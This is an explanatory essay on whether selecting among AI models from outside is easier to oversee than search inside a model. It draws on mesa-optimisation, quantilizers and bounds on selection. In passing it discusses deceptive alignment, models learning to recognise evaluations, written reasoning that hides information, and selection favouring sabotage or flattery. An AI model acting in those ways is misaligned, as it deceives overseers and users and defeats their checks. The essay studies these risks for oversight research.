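# Is optimisation in an outer selection process easier to oversee than optimisation inside a model?

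## What is outer selection, and how does it differ from optimisation inside a model?

Outer selection improves an AI system from outside: people or programs produce several candidates, score them and keep the ones that score well. A candidate can be a single answer, a finished model, a prompt or a whole product. Most training instead adjusts the parameters of one model a little at a time. Some trained models also do some searching or planning when they run. Any of these processes can explain why a system behaves as it does, and it matters for safety which of them people can watch. Some people think outer selection is safer because it is slow, leaves records and has humans in charge. Others worry that selection over many versions and releases adds up to more pressure than anyone keeps track of.

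Optimisation, in the broad sense relevant here, is a search through a space of possibilities in which a score or judgement ranks the candidates found. This criterion is usually a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about, as a user's thumbs-up stands in for a helpful answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper's example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The designer did the searching, by going through possible tools until one worked. A system can therefore be a product of optimisation without optimising anything itself, and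 its behaviour alone does not show whether it is an optimiser.

### Sixty-four variants

Suppose a laboratory wants a better assistant. It trains 64 variants with different data, settings and random starting points, tests them all and releases the best. When the released model is given a hard question, it drafts several answers and a scoring program picks one to return. The laboratory builds the model into a few products, sees which one users prefer and starts the next generation from that one.

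This laboratory runs three outer selection loops. The output loop chooses among answers in seconds, with no person present. The run loop chooses among training runs over weeks, and engineers read the scores. The product loop chooses among deployed products over months, based on the preferences of customers who don't know they are choosing which model the next one will be built from.

Real development has the same parts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a fine-tuning stage in which the team tried four candidate learning rates (which set the size of each training step) side by side for 36 hours. The team then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints (saved copies of a model). After the first release, it continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days. Four candidates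 is far fewer than 64, but the team ran each stage of this later training several times and had already worked out the recipe on smaller models.

### Gradient training, the awkward middle case

Within each of the 64 runs something else goes on. Gradient training starts from one set of weights, the numbers that fix what a neural network computes. It measures the network's error on a batch of data, works out for every weight which way to nudge it so that the error falls, nudges them all, and repeats. In symbols each step is

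s → s − η∇L

where s is the set of weights, L the error or "loss", ∇L the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η the learning rate.

Training a model takes a large number of steps. In the first stage of training, the bigger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, went through 5.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in batches of about 8 million. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that this stage ended at step 656,000, and at step 1,413,814 for the 7-billion-weight model, which used smaller batches. It also lists seven checkpoints of the bigger model. Two neighbouring checkpoints, at steps 60,000 and 238,000, are 178,000 updates apart. Nobody reads these updates, and reading them would reveal little, because each one is a vast number of minute changes to numbers that mean nothing individually. Engineers look at the loss curve and occasional test scores.

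Gradient training therefore doesn't fit neatly into either outer selection or optimisation inside a model. It is outside the model, since the laboratory writes the training program, picks the loss and can switch the program off. But it never compares finished alternatives, because there is only one model at a time and each version overwrites the last.

Whether training by gradient descent counts as selection is partly a matter of definition. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, a paper mostly about biology, argues that it does. His definition requires variation, some states that last longer than others, and a resemblance between each state and the recent ones. In training, random batches supply the variation, weights far from a good solution get large corrections and so do not last, and a small learning rate keeps each version close to its predecessor. An obvious objection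 is that the gradient directs the variation, whereas Darwinian variation is blind. Arthur replies that breeders also control variation in their animals, and the process still meets the standard conditions for evolution by selection. That seems fair as classification, but the comparison with breeding is less useful for oversight, because a breeder can inspect a litter more easily than an overseer can inspect a new set of weights.

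Some methods fall between outer selection and optimisation inside a model. In evolution strategies, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes them, a program copies a model many times, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and then shifts the original weights towards the noise that scored well. The program scores candidates, as in an outer loop, but no single copy survives, and the combined step approximates a gradient. These methods matter in practice because *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results with evolution strategies on models with billions of weights.

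Reinforcement learning, which scores what a model does and makes well-scoring behaviour more likely, adds a further complication. Alex Mallen's essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats this as selection among "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that push it towards some actions. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward, so a developer can know the reward exactly and still not know which pattern caused the rewarded behaviour. Mallen also describes a rival view, in which training builds patterns into the model step by step and the order of the steps matters a great deal. For example, a few early penalties might stop a model from ever trying a trick that would have earned reward later. He finds this view somewhat plausible, and concedes that his own model would predict little if it were true.

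### Search by the trained model

Inner optimisation is search or planning that a trained model carries out when it runs, and the clearest cases come from games. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Earlier researchers had found that its network learned to represent future moves and use them in choosing its current move. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which the right move appeared in the network's middle layers but was overridden in the late layers, which favour safe play. When they steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. So finding the search inside a model may not be enough to predict what the model will do.

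The evidence for language models is thinner. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for plans inside Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, which are small by 2026 standards. Before writing "accountant", a model can have an internal feature for that word that causes it to write "an" instead of "a". This ability grows with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Representing a word in advance is not the same as searching among possible words, so the result falls short of showing an optimiser in the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues.

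Such planning is easier to see when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many do, because people can read the steps. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts this with latent planning, which takes place entirely in a model's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers of its computation. To identify latent planning, a researcher has to show both that the activations contain information about a plan and that the model uses it. The paper finds that a model does not necessarily use this information, even when there are strong signs that it is present.

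A model's written plans can also mislead. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model that had learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. The model wrote explicit if-then plans and misdescribed the board in the same response, but still chose the optimal move. This behaviour fits better with a model reacting to features of the prompt than with one searching over correctly represented positions. It is weak evidence about harder tasks because, as Hubinger and colleagues had already noted, simple rules can solve noughts and crosses perfectly.

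### The process that trains and the optimiser that may result

Hubinger and colleagues call the process that trains a model the base optimiser, and its criterion the base objective. The base optimiser is usually a gradient-based method. If the trained model runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta", meaning one level below), and the criterion of that search is the mesa-objective.

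Developers choose the base objective but cannot specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever goal happened to produce good performance during training. The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and the difference appears only when the agent meets a blue door. After training, a mesa-optimiser's actions depend on the goal it has, and the base objective no longer affects them.

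Outer selection fits this scheme only partly. Hubinger and colleagues mention a layer above the base optimiser, a meta-optimiser that might tune the training process, and the run loop partly acts as one when the 64 variants differ in learning rate. But the run loop also judges finished models, on tests that need not resemble the training loss. This gives the laboratory a second chance to catch a bad goal, but only if the tests can distinguish it from the intended one. If all the doors in the test suite are red as well, a model that seeks doors and a model that seeks red things will tie, and the laboratory might ship either.

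### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to that paper, which in his view had covered only half of optimisation. A selection process can construct any option, score it, and then try another. Only the final choice counts, and the earlier attempts serve just as information. A control process gets only one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which takes readings and corrects its course as it flies. The strength of a selection process is fairly objective, because the options and the criterion are given and one can compare the winner with a random draw. To rate the missile, one has to imagine the courses it did not take, and people may reasonably imagine different ones.

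Selection can happen inside a controller as well as outside it. A chess program is a controller because every move it makes in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many. Demski thinks that putting a search inside is the best known way to build a powerful controller.

The laboratory's loops differ in this respect. The run loop is close to pure selection because all 64 models exist, engineers can retest any of them, and the 63 rejected models never reach a user. In the product loop, every version affects real people during the comparison, and nobody can rerun the same months with a different release. This resembles the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler learns about each slot machine only by paying to play it, and which Demski counts as control.

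Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) suggests that the outermost loop may be control, though he too finds it tempting to treat selection as the outer loop and control as the inner one. He thinks people get their selection criteria by constantly steering to maintain a certain picture of themselves. He is writing about human agents, in a post he describes as abstract musings, but the same question arises for a laboratory, because people create its test suite and adjust it as they go. Demski ends his own essay unsure, and allows that the distinction between selection and control may be better for classifying kinds of analysis than kinds of object.

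### How much optimisation, as opposed to where

Where optimisation happens is a separate question from how much of it there is. An output loop may choose between two drafts or among a million. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation power by how many times a process halves the space of possibilities, with each halving counting as one bit. They point out that the same power can go into picking a finely tuned model or into the model's own picking of finely tuned actions.

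The amount of optimisation a selection process does depends a good deal on whether selection is repeated. Arthur uses an old example from Richard Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 letter wheels and one target phrase. At one guess a second, random guessing would take about 10^25 years. If each correct letter stays fixed once found, the expected time is about ten minutes. The gain depends on feedback that gives credit for partial success, and on keeping what has already worked. A laboratory that picks one model out of 64 and stops there has selected only once. If it builds each generation on the last winner, selection can accumulate, even if it never trains more than 64 models at a time.

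### What oversight consists of

Oversight of an optimising process has four parts, and each can fail separately. First, the overseer has to know the criterion. For the run loop, that is a list of tests, but "users preferred it" could mean that a product was accurate, flattering or cheap. Second, the overseer has to know how strong the selection was, meaning how many candidates there were and over how many rounds. A laboratory that reports 64 variants after discarding 200 others without reporting them has selected more strongly than its records show. Third, the overseer has to be able to examine the candidates, including the rejected ones. Fourth, the overseer needs the power to stop the process before its result spreads.

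The last part is having tests that still give valid evidence. A held-out test is one whose results have influenced neither the training nor the choice among candidates. The Olmo 3 team set aside a group of benchmarks for this purpose and did not run its models on them before release. It is hard to keep a test held out when developers dislike the results, retrain the model and test again. Mallen counts this cycle as a selection pressure in addition to reinforcement learning. He warns that developers may train against tests that closely resemble their own evaluations, so that the model learns to behave well in evaluations or gets better at recognising them. He thinks this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

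## Why would outer selection be easier to oversee?

Outer selection might be easier to oversee because an overseer can see more of the process. A laboratory that keeps one model out of 64 can list the tests it used and compare all 64 models, whereas anyone who suspects a single model of planning has to find the plan in its activations. This optimistic argument has six premises, and each helps only if a further condition holds.

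1. Someone writes the criterion down, so other people can read it and object to it. The written criterion then has to be the one that really decides which candidate survives.
2. People can inspect the candidates before they adopt one. Inspection has to be capable of revealing the faults that matter, and the inspectors must be free to reject every candidate.
3. The loop is slow. Each round has to take longer than people need to notice a problem and step in, which rules out a program that picks among draft answers in seconds.
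4. Each step leaves a record. The record has to cover losers and abandoned attempts as well as the winner, and somebody has to read it.
5. A person decides. That person needs to know something the score does not already show, and needs the standing to refuse.
6. The loop has no foresight. It compares candidates that already exist and has no picture of its overseer, so it cannot plan around one. For this to be reassuring, the candidates must lack such foresight too, and selection must not favour those that happen to slip past the tests.

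Only the claim about foresight follows from what selection is. The other five claims describe how people often run selection, and a laboratory could drop any of those practices to save time or money.

### Written scores and real choices

Some teams write the whole criterion down. In *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, a program chooses between two checkpoints by sampling four answers to each of 313 maths problems, which overlap with neither the training prompts nor the final test. It keeps the checkpoint with the higher average score if the difference is statistically significant, and the smaller checkpoint otherwise. The paper lists all seven decisions, so a reader can check each one against the rule. In two of them, the program kept the checkpoint with the slightly lower score because it was smaller, a practical preference that readers can see in the written rule.

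A clear selection criterion can still be a weak check. *PragReST* (2026) trained models to grasp what speakers imply and used a fixed rule to avoid hand-picking a checkpoint. The rule was to keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a fresh set of questions, the same set for every checkpoint. But this accuracy is the training reward computed on new questions, so a fault that the reward doesn't penalise won't count against a checkpoint either.

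In other cases, the written score is only part of the criterion. The *Olmo 3* team used benchmarks to shortlist fine-tuned checkpoints. It then asked each one a series of "vibe-test" questions, informal prompts that give people a feel for how a model behaves, and used the answers to help make the final choice. It used the same questions again after preference tuning, a later stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Impressions of a model's behaviour are harder for others to compare than benchmark scores, because they exist mainly in the minds of the people who formed them.

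People can record some of this. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) attempts to do so for ordinary users, drawing on YouTube videos and Reddit threads in which someone tried a model on a particular task and judged it by subjective criteria. For each case, it records the task and the words used to praise or fault the model. A laboratory could keep similar notes on its own choices, although notes written after a decision may justify it more than explain it.

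Developers may relax even a strict selection rule when no candidate meets it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose developers fixed their rule for choosing a checkpoint before the pilot runs. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to translate about as well as an earlier one, use tools at least as well, and pass tests of how it handled questions about its identity and about people in crisis. From the eligible checkpoints, the developers would choose the earliest one that scored within two points of the best at chat. No checkpoint was eligible, so they waived one item of the identity test, which the released model still fails, and chose the checkpoint from step 700. They report four other departures from their written plans. For example, they went ahead with a round of repair training that had failed its own stopping test, and they released the chosen checkpoint although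 it had met a sealed comparison rule against only one of two opponents.

Smaller departures appear in other projects. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a method for getting models to disclose behaviours that their ordinary answers conceal. The researchers split their 100 test prompts in half at random 200 times, and each time picked the checkpoint that did best on one half. In one setting this rule chose the step-125 checkpoint in 156 of the 200 splits, but the researchers reported the step-25 checkpoint because its self-reports were broader. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports scores for 22 merged models, made by averaging the weights of several checkpoints, but the developers kept the checkpoint they had already selected.

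These developers disclosed what they did, and readers can recognise the departures only because the rule was written down. Writing down the criterion therefore has a real benefit, but a smaller one than the optimistic argument claims, since someone who had read only the rule would have predicted the wrong checkpoint for *Agaram 2.5B*, or none at all. All of these projects also chose to publish their methods. A company has further reasons to override a score, such as the cost of running a model or a rival's launch date, and fewer reasons to write them down.

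### Agents made of readable parts

Candidates are easiest to inspect when they consist of text. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, based a safety argument on this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), a post about whether to publish what evaluators learn about language-model agents. These agents, of which AutoGPT was a well-known example at the time, are programs that repeatedly call a language model to break a goal into steps and carry them out. The alternative is to train the whole system end to end on its final results, letting the intermediate steps take whatever form works.

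Christiano argues that an agent like AutoGPT uses the language model's guess about what a person would do at every step, so it would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to define success as a number, so the agent has no number to game. An agent assembled from parts can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model inside it. Christiano thinks this makes it much less likely that the model will be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. He ties that risk to the complexity of the model being optimised end to end. Finally, people who understand the parts can more easily tell what the whole agent is doing, and they have more places to intervene.

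This supports outer selection only in part, because Christiano trusts interfaces that people design rather than interfaces produced by optimisation. A team that tries thousands of agent designs and keeps the top scorer is also optimising the interfaces, but from outside the model. The winning design may be written in plain English and still succeed for reasons nobody on the team intended.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a parallel case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). One of their examples is Smallville, a simulated town where a language model drives each inhabitant and a file stores the inhabitant's observations, general conclusions and daily plans in ordinary English. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day winning over his neighbours, and anyone who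 opens his file can see why. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that beliefs and desires explain such an agent's behaviour as they explain a person's. They conclude that the rise of these agents should cut the estimated probability of a catastrophic loss of control over general AI by about a factor of ten, but say the actual reduction depends on how widely developers adopt the design.

In the first reply to Christiano's post, habryka questioned whether developers would adopt this approach. He wrote that splitting tasks into readable pieces barely improved performance in 2023 and that AutoGPT did not actually work. He added that training on human ratings already favoured short answers, which pushed planning inside the model, and that developers would probably go on to train agents in complicated game-like environments. His best guess was that the fastest path to capable agents was "more end-to-end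 training on complicated environments", which he considered one of the worst ways for AI to develop if people want to audit or align it.

In reply, Christiano predicted that models that reason in writing and use tools would pull further ahead of models that answer immediately. He gave a 50% chance that delegating sub-problems to processes that see only their own part would help about as much as written reasoning does. He thought end-to-end optimisation would improve performance marginally at most, and that models trained this way would still write steps that people could superficially follow. Another commenter brought up Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well because of the program built around its language model. Habryka suspected that Voyager was built this way only because its developers were outside OpenAI and could not train the model, and that OpenAI would have used reinforcement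 learning.

### Which way agents have gone

Development has mostly gone the way habryka expected. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, survey the change and put it in two formulas. In the older, pipeline-based kind of agent,

a = f(π)

where π is the language model's own way of choosing what to do, f is a hand-built program around it, and a is the action that results. In the newer, "model-native" kind, the agent's way of choosing simply is π, and f drops out.

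The survey's examples show abilities moving from outer pipelines into the model. OpenAI's o1 learned to plan through large-scale reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek found with R1 that rewards for final outcomes were enough to train reasoning. OpenAI's o3 learned when to call on tools. Google's first Deep Research agent, which searches the web and writes reports, followed an engineered pipeline, whereas OpenAI trained its own version to work out the whole research process for itself. Sang and colleagues favour the change because they regard pipelines as rigid and brittle, but they grant that pipelines were modular and to some degree interpretable. They also warn that rewarding outcomes may teach a research agent to rely on chance correlations instead of facts.

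Work from 2026 continues in this direction but keeps the surrounding program. *Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling* (2026) merges models to give a search agent a head start in using its tools, then improves the agent with reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) covers a process that changes training data, weights and harness together. The harness is the program that connects a model to its tools and instructions. Each version is part readable text and part neural network, and the process keeps or drops it according to its score on 50 tasks.

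Christiano's guess that end-to-end optimisation would hardly matter looks wrong. His prediction about readable steps has done better, since models trained with reinforcement learning, such as Olmo 3 Think, do write out their reasoning before they answer. People disagree about how much this helps an overseer. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from late 2024, distinguishes whether a system consists of many language-model calls from whether open-ended reinforcement learning shaped the model that answers them. On this view, an assembled system is relatively safe as long as the model inside it learned mainly by imitating text. Once training rewards final results, the model will write whatever steps lead to them, and those steps may carry hidden information or misrepresent its reasoning.

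In the comments, one reader objected that written reasoning still moves some of the computation out of the black box and into text, and that regular paraphrasing during training could remove hidden messages. Another replied that the text gives only an incomplete picture of a process that is still just as opaque. They disagree less than it seems, because the first reader accepts that the text can mislead but thinks the problem is tractable. An overseer can use a candidate's written steps as some evidence about the candidate, but has to compare them with what it does.

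### Opaque candidates

Selection does not make a neural network readable. The winner's weights are as hard to interpret as those of the 63 losers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a single neuron may store information about both dogs and cars. The language model inside a Smallville agent is also hard to interpret, even if the agent's files are readable.

Developers sometimes go further and adopt a network that no training run produced. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training several versions of a model that handles text and images, scoring them on an internal benchmark suite, and averaging the weights of the best. The *Olmo 3* team made its fine-tuned reasoning checkpoint by similarly merging two checkpoints trained with different learning rates.

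The recipe for such a merge explains very little about the result. In one sequence from *VibeTraining-Bench*, a system that mixed two models in proportions of 0.25 and 0.75 solved 12 of the 50 tasks. With the same harness and proportions of 0.30 and 0.70, the system solved 5. With so few tasks, chance may account for much of the gap. Even so, an overseer with the full log would know exactly what went into each system but not why one did better.

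Inspecting candidates like these means running them and watching what they do. Outer selection can help because it produces other models to compare each one with. If 63 models refuse a dangerous request and one complies, that one deserves attention even though nobody can read its weights. But comparison won't reveal a fault that all the models share. Methods that get a model to report its own hidden behaviour might find more, but they raise the same difficulty, because the self-report researchers also had to train their method and then choose among its checkpoints by score.

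### The outer loop as a backstop

An outer loop could be worth having even if nobody can read the candidates, because it selects them by their results. The essayist Gwern argues similarly in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He suggests that many systems consist of two nested optimisers. The inner one learns quickly from plentiful signals but may learn the wrong thing. The outer one is slow and wasteful, but its loss, such as death or bankruptcy, is the real outcome and not an estimate of it. For example, a company can guide its decisions by any internal measure, such as its number of daily users, but it will go bankrupt if it never makes a profit.

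One of his examples is a population of 30 AI agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. The aim was to win, but a win or a loss gives at most one bit of information about everything a team did, so learning from wins alone would have been extremely slow. Within each match, the agents instead learned from points for flags and attacks. After each set of matches, an outer loop replaced weak agents with altered copies of strong ones, based on who had won. This also changed how the agents rewarded themselves during play. If a line of agents learned to score points while losing matches, the outer loop would eventually replace it.

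But outer selection is inefficient. According to Gwern, evolutionary methods need three to ten times as much experience on simple video games as methods that trace credit back into the network, and more on harder problems. An overseer who relies on outer selection also learns only that a candidate failed, not what was wrong with it or whether its replacement has the same flaw. Similarly, when a company fails after making millions of decisions, the market outcome doesn't show which decision was fatal.

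Gwern's examples, though not about AI safety, show the limits of this kind of backstop. It corrects errors only after they have happened. A bankrupt company's customers have already lost their money, and a big company can take decades to fail, as the retailer Sears did. So slowness, which in the optimistic argument gives people time to step in, also gives a bad candidate time to do damage. The loop also corrects only errors that it survives. Natural selection and markets can survive failures because other organisms and firms carry on, and a bad Quake agent only loses a match. If a single failure could destroy the whole population, or the people who run the loop, there would be no next round to correct it.

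A backstop also has to be something the inner learner cannot disable. Gwern treats the painfulness of pain as an outer loss that keeps people from wrecking their bodies in pursuit of their plans. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks for patients who could not feel pain, to warn them of dangerous heat or pressure. The patients ignored the warnings. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the harmful thing, and switched it on again.

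Gwern's outer loss is trustworthy because it measures the real outcome directly. The laboratory's run loop instead scores models on tests, which are proxies, like the points in a Quake match. Sales and serious accidents are harder to fake than test scores, but sales measure what customers will pay for, and an accident counts against a model only after the harm is done.

Selection among AI models may also be much faster and stronger than selection among companies. Gwern notes that companies hardly evolve because a successful one cannot copy itself faithfully, and he expects this to change as companies gradually turn into software. Models are already software, so a laboratory can copy the most successful one exactly, alter the copies and start the next round immediately.

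## How can selection be measured in bits?

The strength of a selection process depends on how many candidates it compares and how picky it is, and one number can express both. The usual definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, find the share that are at least as good as the one reached, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

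bits = −log2(share of outcomes at least as good)

A process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because 2 in 8 are at least that good. A one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because optimised results can be so improbable that the plain odds become unwieldy. Getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book, for example, would take far more than a trillion shuffles.

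Selection can be measured in bits by counting how many times it halves the pool of candidates. A laboratory that keeps the best of 64 models exerts 6 bits of selection, because halving 64 six times leaves one. Keeping the best of N candidates exerts log2 N bits, the maximum possible for a pool of that size. A less strict choice exerts fewer bits, so accepting any model from the better half of the 64 exerts only one.

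Yudkowsky's measure gives a slightly different answer when it ranks the winner against every model the laboratory might have trained, rather than only the 64 it did train. The best of 64 then scores 6.8 bits on average. A single model kept without any comparison scores 1.4 on average, because a random draw sometimes lands near the top, where the logarithm gives high scores. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Another later distinguished power, which shows in the outcome, from effort or pressure, which depends on how the search was run. An overseer mostly wants to know the pressure, which log2 N describes.

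### How common a rare trait can become

Counting candidates also limits what selection can do. Suppose an overseer fears some trait, such as a tendency to sabotage its users' work, that a training recipe produces in a fraction p of models. The laboratory trains N models independently and keeps one. That model can have the trait only if at least one of the N has it. The chance that all N lack it is (1 − p)^N, so

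P(kept model has the trait) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If 1 in 10,000 models has a trait, the chance that a model chosen from 64 has it is at most 0.64%. Choosing among 64 models is six bits of selection, and each bit can at most double the probability of the trait, so six bits can multiply it by at most 64.

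The overseer can use this bound without knowing the selection criterion, because the bound would hold even if the laboratory's tests secretly selected only for sabotage. The chance of the trait stays at 1 in 10,000 if the tests are unrelated to it, and falls if they select against it.

The table gives the highest possible chance that the winner has the trait, for pools of different sizes.

| Share of candidates with the trait | Best of 4 | Best of 64 | Best of 10,000 |
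|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0064% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.64% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 47% | almost 100% |

The simple bound Np rules nothing out once N reaches 1/p, because a probability can't exceed 1. The exact expression still gives 63% at that point, but it soon stops being useful too. With 64 candidates and a trait found in 1 of 20, it allows a chance of 96%. So the bound is reassuring only for traits much rarer than 1 in N. Few laboratories could train 10,000 large models to choose from, but a program that picks among draft answers can easily produce 10,000 drafts.

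It is also hard to know p. An overseer who could recognise the trait would check the winner for it and would not need the bound. The bound matters most for traits that the tests miss, and nobody can count how often those occur. For these traits, the overseer has to judge p from the training recipe, and the bound is only as reliable as that judgement.

The candidates may also share a fault because they have a common origin. If all 64 models start from one pretrained model that has the fault, all 64 have it. Np remains valid if p is the chance of the fault before the shared model is trained. But once that model has the fault, p is close to 1 for every model built on it, and choosing among them won't help avoid it.

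### When winners seed the next round

The bound assumes that every candidate comes from the same reference distribution, the spread of candidates that would appear without selection. A laboratory that builds each generation on the previous generation's winner breaks this assumption.

Suppose that a graded trait, such as how readily a model flatters its users, follows a bell curve across models. A laboratory trains 64 models and keeps the one its users prefer, which is the most flattering. It then trains 64 descendants of that model, which vary around it as widely as the first 64 varied around their mean, and repeats the process. The most flattering of 64 models is on average about 2.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, so after ten rounds the winner is about 23 standard deviations above the original mean. If the laboratory had instead drawn all 640 models from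 the original distribution, the most flattering would have been only about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

In the original distribution, a model 23 standard deviations from the mean would occur about once in 10^117 draws. An overseer who took p from the first generation and multiplied it by 640 would have ruled this outcome out. But each new generation has its own reference distribution, centred on the previous generation's winner.

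The overseer can correct the calculation by comparing the result with ten generations in which the laboratory picks every parent at random. Selection can then multiply an outcome's chance by up to 64 in each round, or by up to 64^10 = 2^60 over all ten. This bound is correct but nearly useless, since it rules out only outcomes rarer than about one in 10^18. Real lineages would probably not keep producing equally wide variation, so ten rounds might move flattery much less than in this example. Even so, an overseer can learn little from a count of 640 candidates without the number of rounds and a record of which models were built on which.

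### Choosing at random from the top

The same arithmetic underlies a proposal for making powerful agents less dangerous. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested replacing agents that take the highest-scoring action with what she called quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and chooses at random from the top fraction (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

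Carey (2019) states the guarantee formally in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If the top fraction is q, and D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes that action with probability at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, which makes each remaining action up to 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer that uses the top 1 in 64 therefore has the same limit as keeping the best of 64, since neither can make an action more than 64 times as likely.

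Taylor applied this limit to harm that the score leaves out. On average, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much of this harm as the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random pick from the good-looking apples is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

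A laboratory could apply this to its run loop by training 64 models and releasing one at random from the best 16. This would be 2 bits of selection, compared with 6 for releasing the single best model. A trait found in 1 of 10,000 models would then appear in the released model at most 0.04% of the time, instead of at most 0.64%. The released model would usually score somewhat worse than the best one.

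Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on how the score can be wrong. The guarantee holds when the score overestimates performance, so that it leaves out only harms. But if unmeasured benefits can also be arbitrarily large, the trusted distribution may look acceptable on average only because some wonderful actions make up for terrible ones. A quantilizer might discard the wonderful actions and keep the terrible ones, and Carey proves that it then has no guarantee.

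Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games in which the given score was a poor guide to the real aim. In one, the aim was to move a simulated hopping robot forward, but the score measured how far the robot leaned forward. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. In all three games, quantilizers that imitated the better-scoring human demonstrations did better at the real aim than agents that maximised the score. In the hopping game, the strictest quantilizer, which used the top 1%, also clearly beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent. One of these was a pinball game, the only game for which the theory gave any guarantee. Carey notes that a real quantilizer learns from a sample of demonstrations and copies them imperfectly, and that the theorem doesn't account for either source of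 error.

Repetition weakens quantilizers, as it weakens the Np bound. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, each harmful step can become 10 times as likely, and a particular sequence of ten harmful steps can become 10^10 times as likely. The method also depends heavily on the starting distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted one would come from. A laboratory's starting distribution is whatever its training recipe produces, and the laboratory may have little reason to trust it except that earlier models caused no great trouble.

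### More candidates, smaller gains

Adding candidates brings diminishing improvements. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the expected best of 100 about 2.5, and the expected best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 takes a hundred times as much work and roughly doubles the gain. It also makes the Np limit on a rare trait a hundred times looser. The trait may not become more common, but the overseer can no longer rule it out by counting. A large search would gain more if scores had a longer upper tail than a bell curve.

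Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a similar limit without assuming a bell curve. They study a model that drafts n answers and returns the one a scoring program rates highest. By the same program's scores, this answer beats a single unselected answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because all n + 1 independently drafted answers are equally likely to score highest, and n of them were candidates for selection. The limit is 91% for 10 answers and 98.5% for 64, so drafting more barely raises it.

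John Wentworth's essay *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) takes this further, using hiring as its example. Requiring above-median maths skills takes one bit of selection, and requiring someone in the top 1 in 32 at writing takes five. If the skills are independent, the bits add up, and an employer who needs k bits has to test about 2^k people. Wentworth estimates that testing everyone in the world would give only about 34 bits, and selection can't find anyone better than the best person alive. If the skills are correlated, the employer can test fewer people, but Wentworth thinks the number still grows exponentially unless the correlations rise quickly as the list of skills gets longer.

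Training has no such ceiling in principle. The time needed to teach two independent skills is the sum of the times for each, so training time grows linearly as skills are added. Wentworth asks why schools and companies still seem to rely mostly on selection. One theory he offers is that a training programme needs a test to show whether it works, and the same test can be used to select people instead, which is cheaper as long as few bits are needed.

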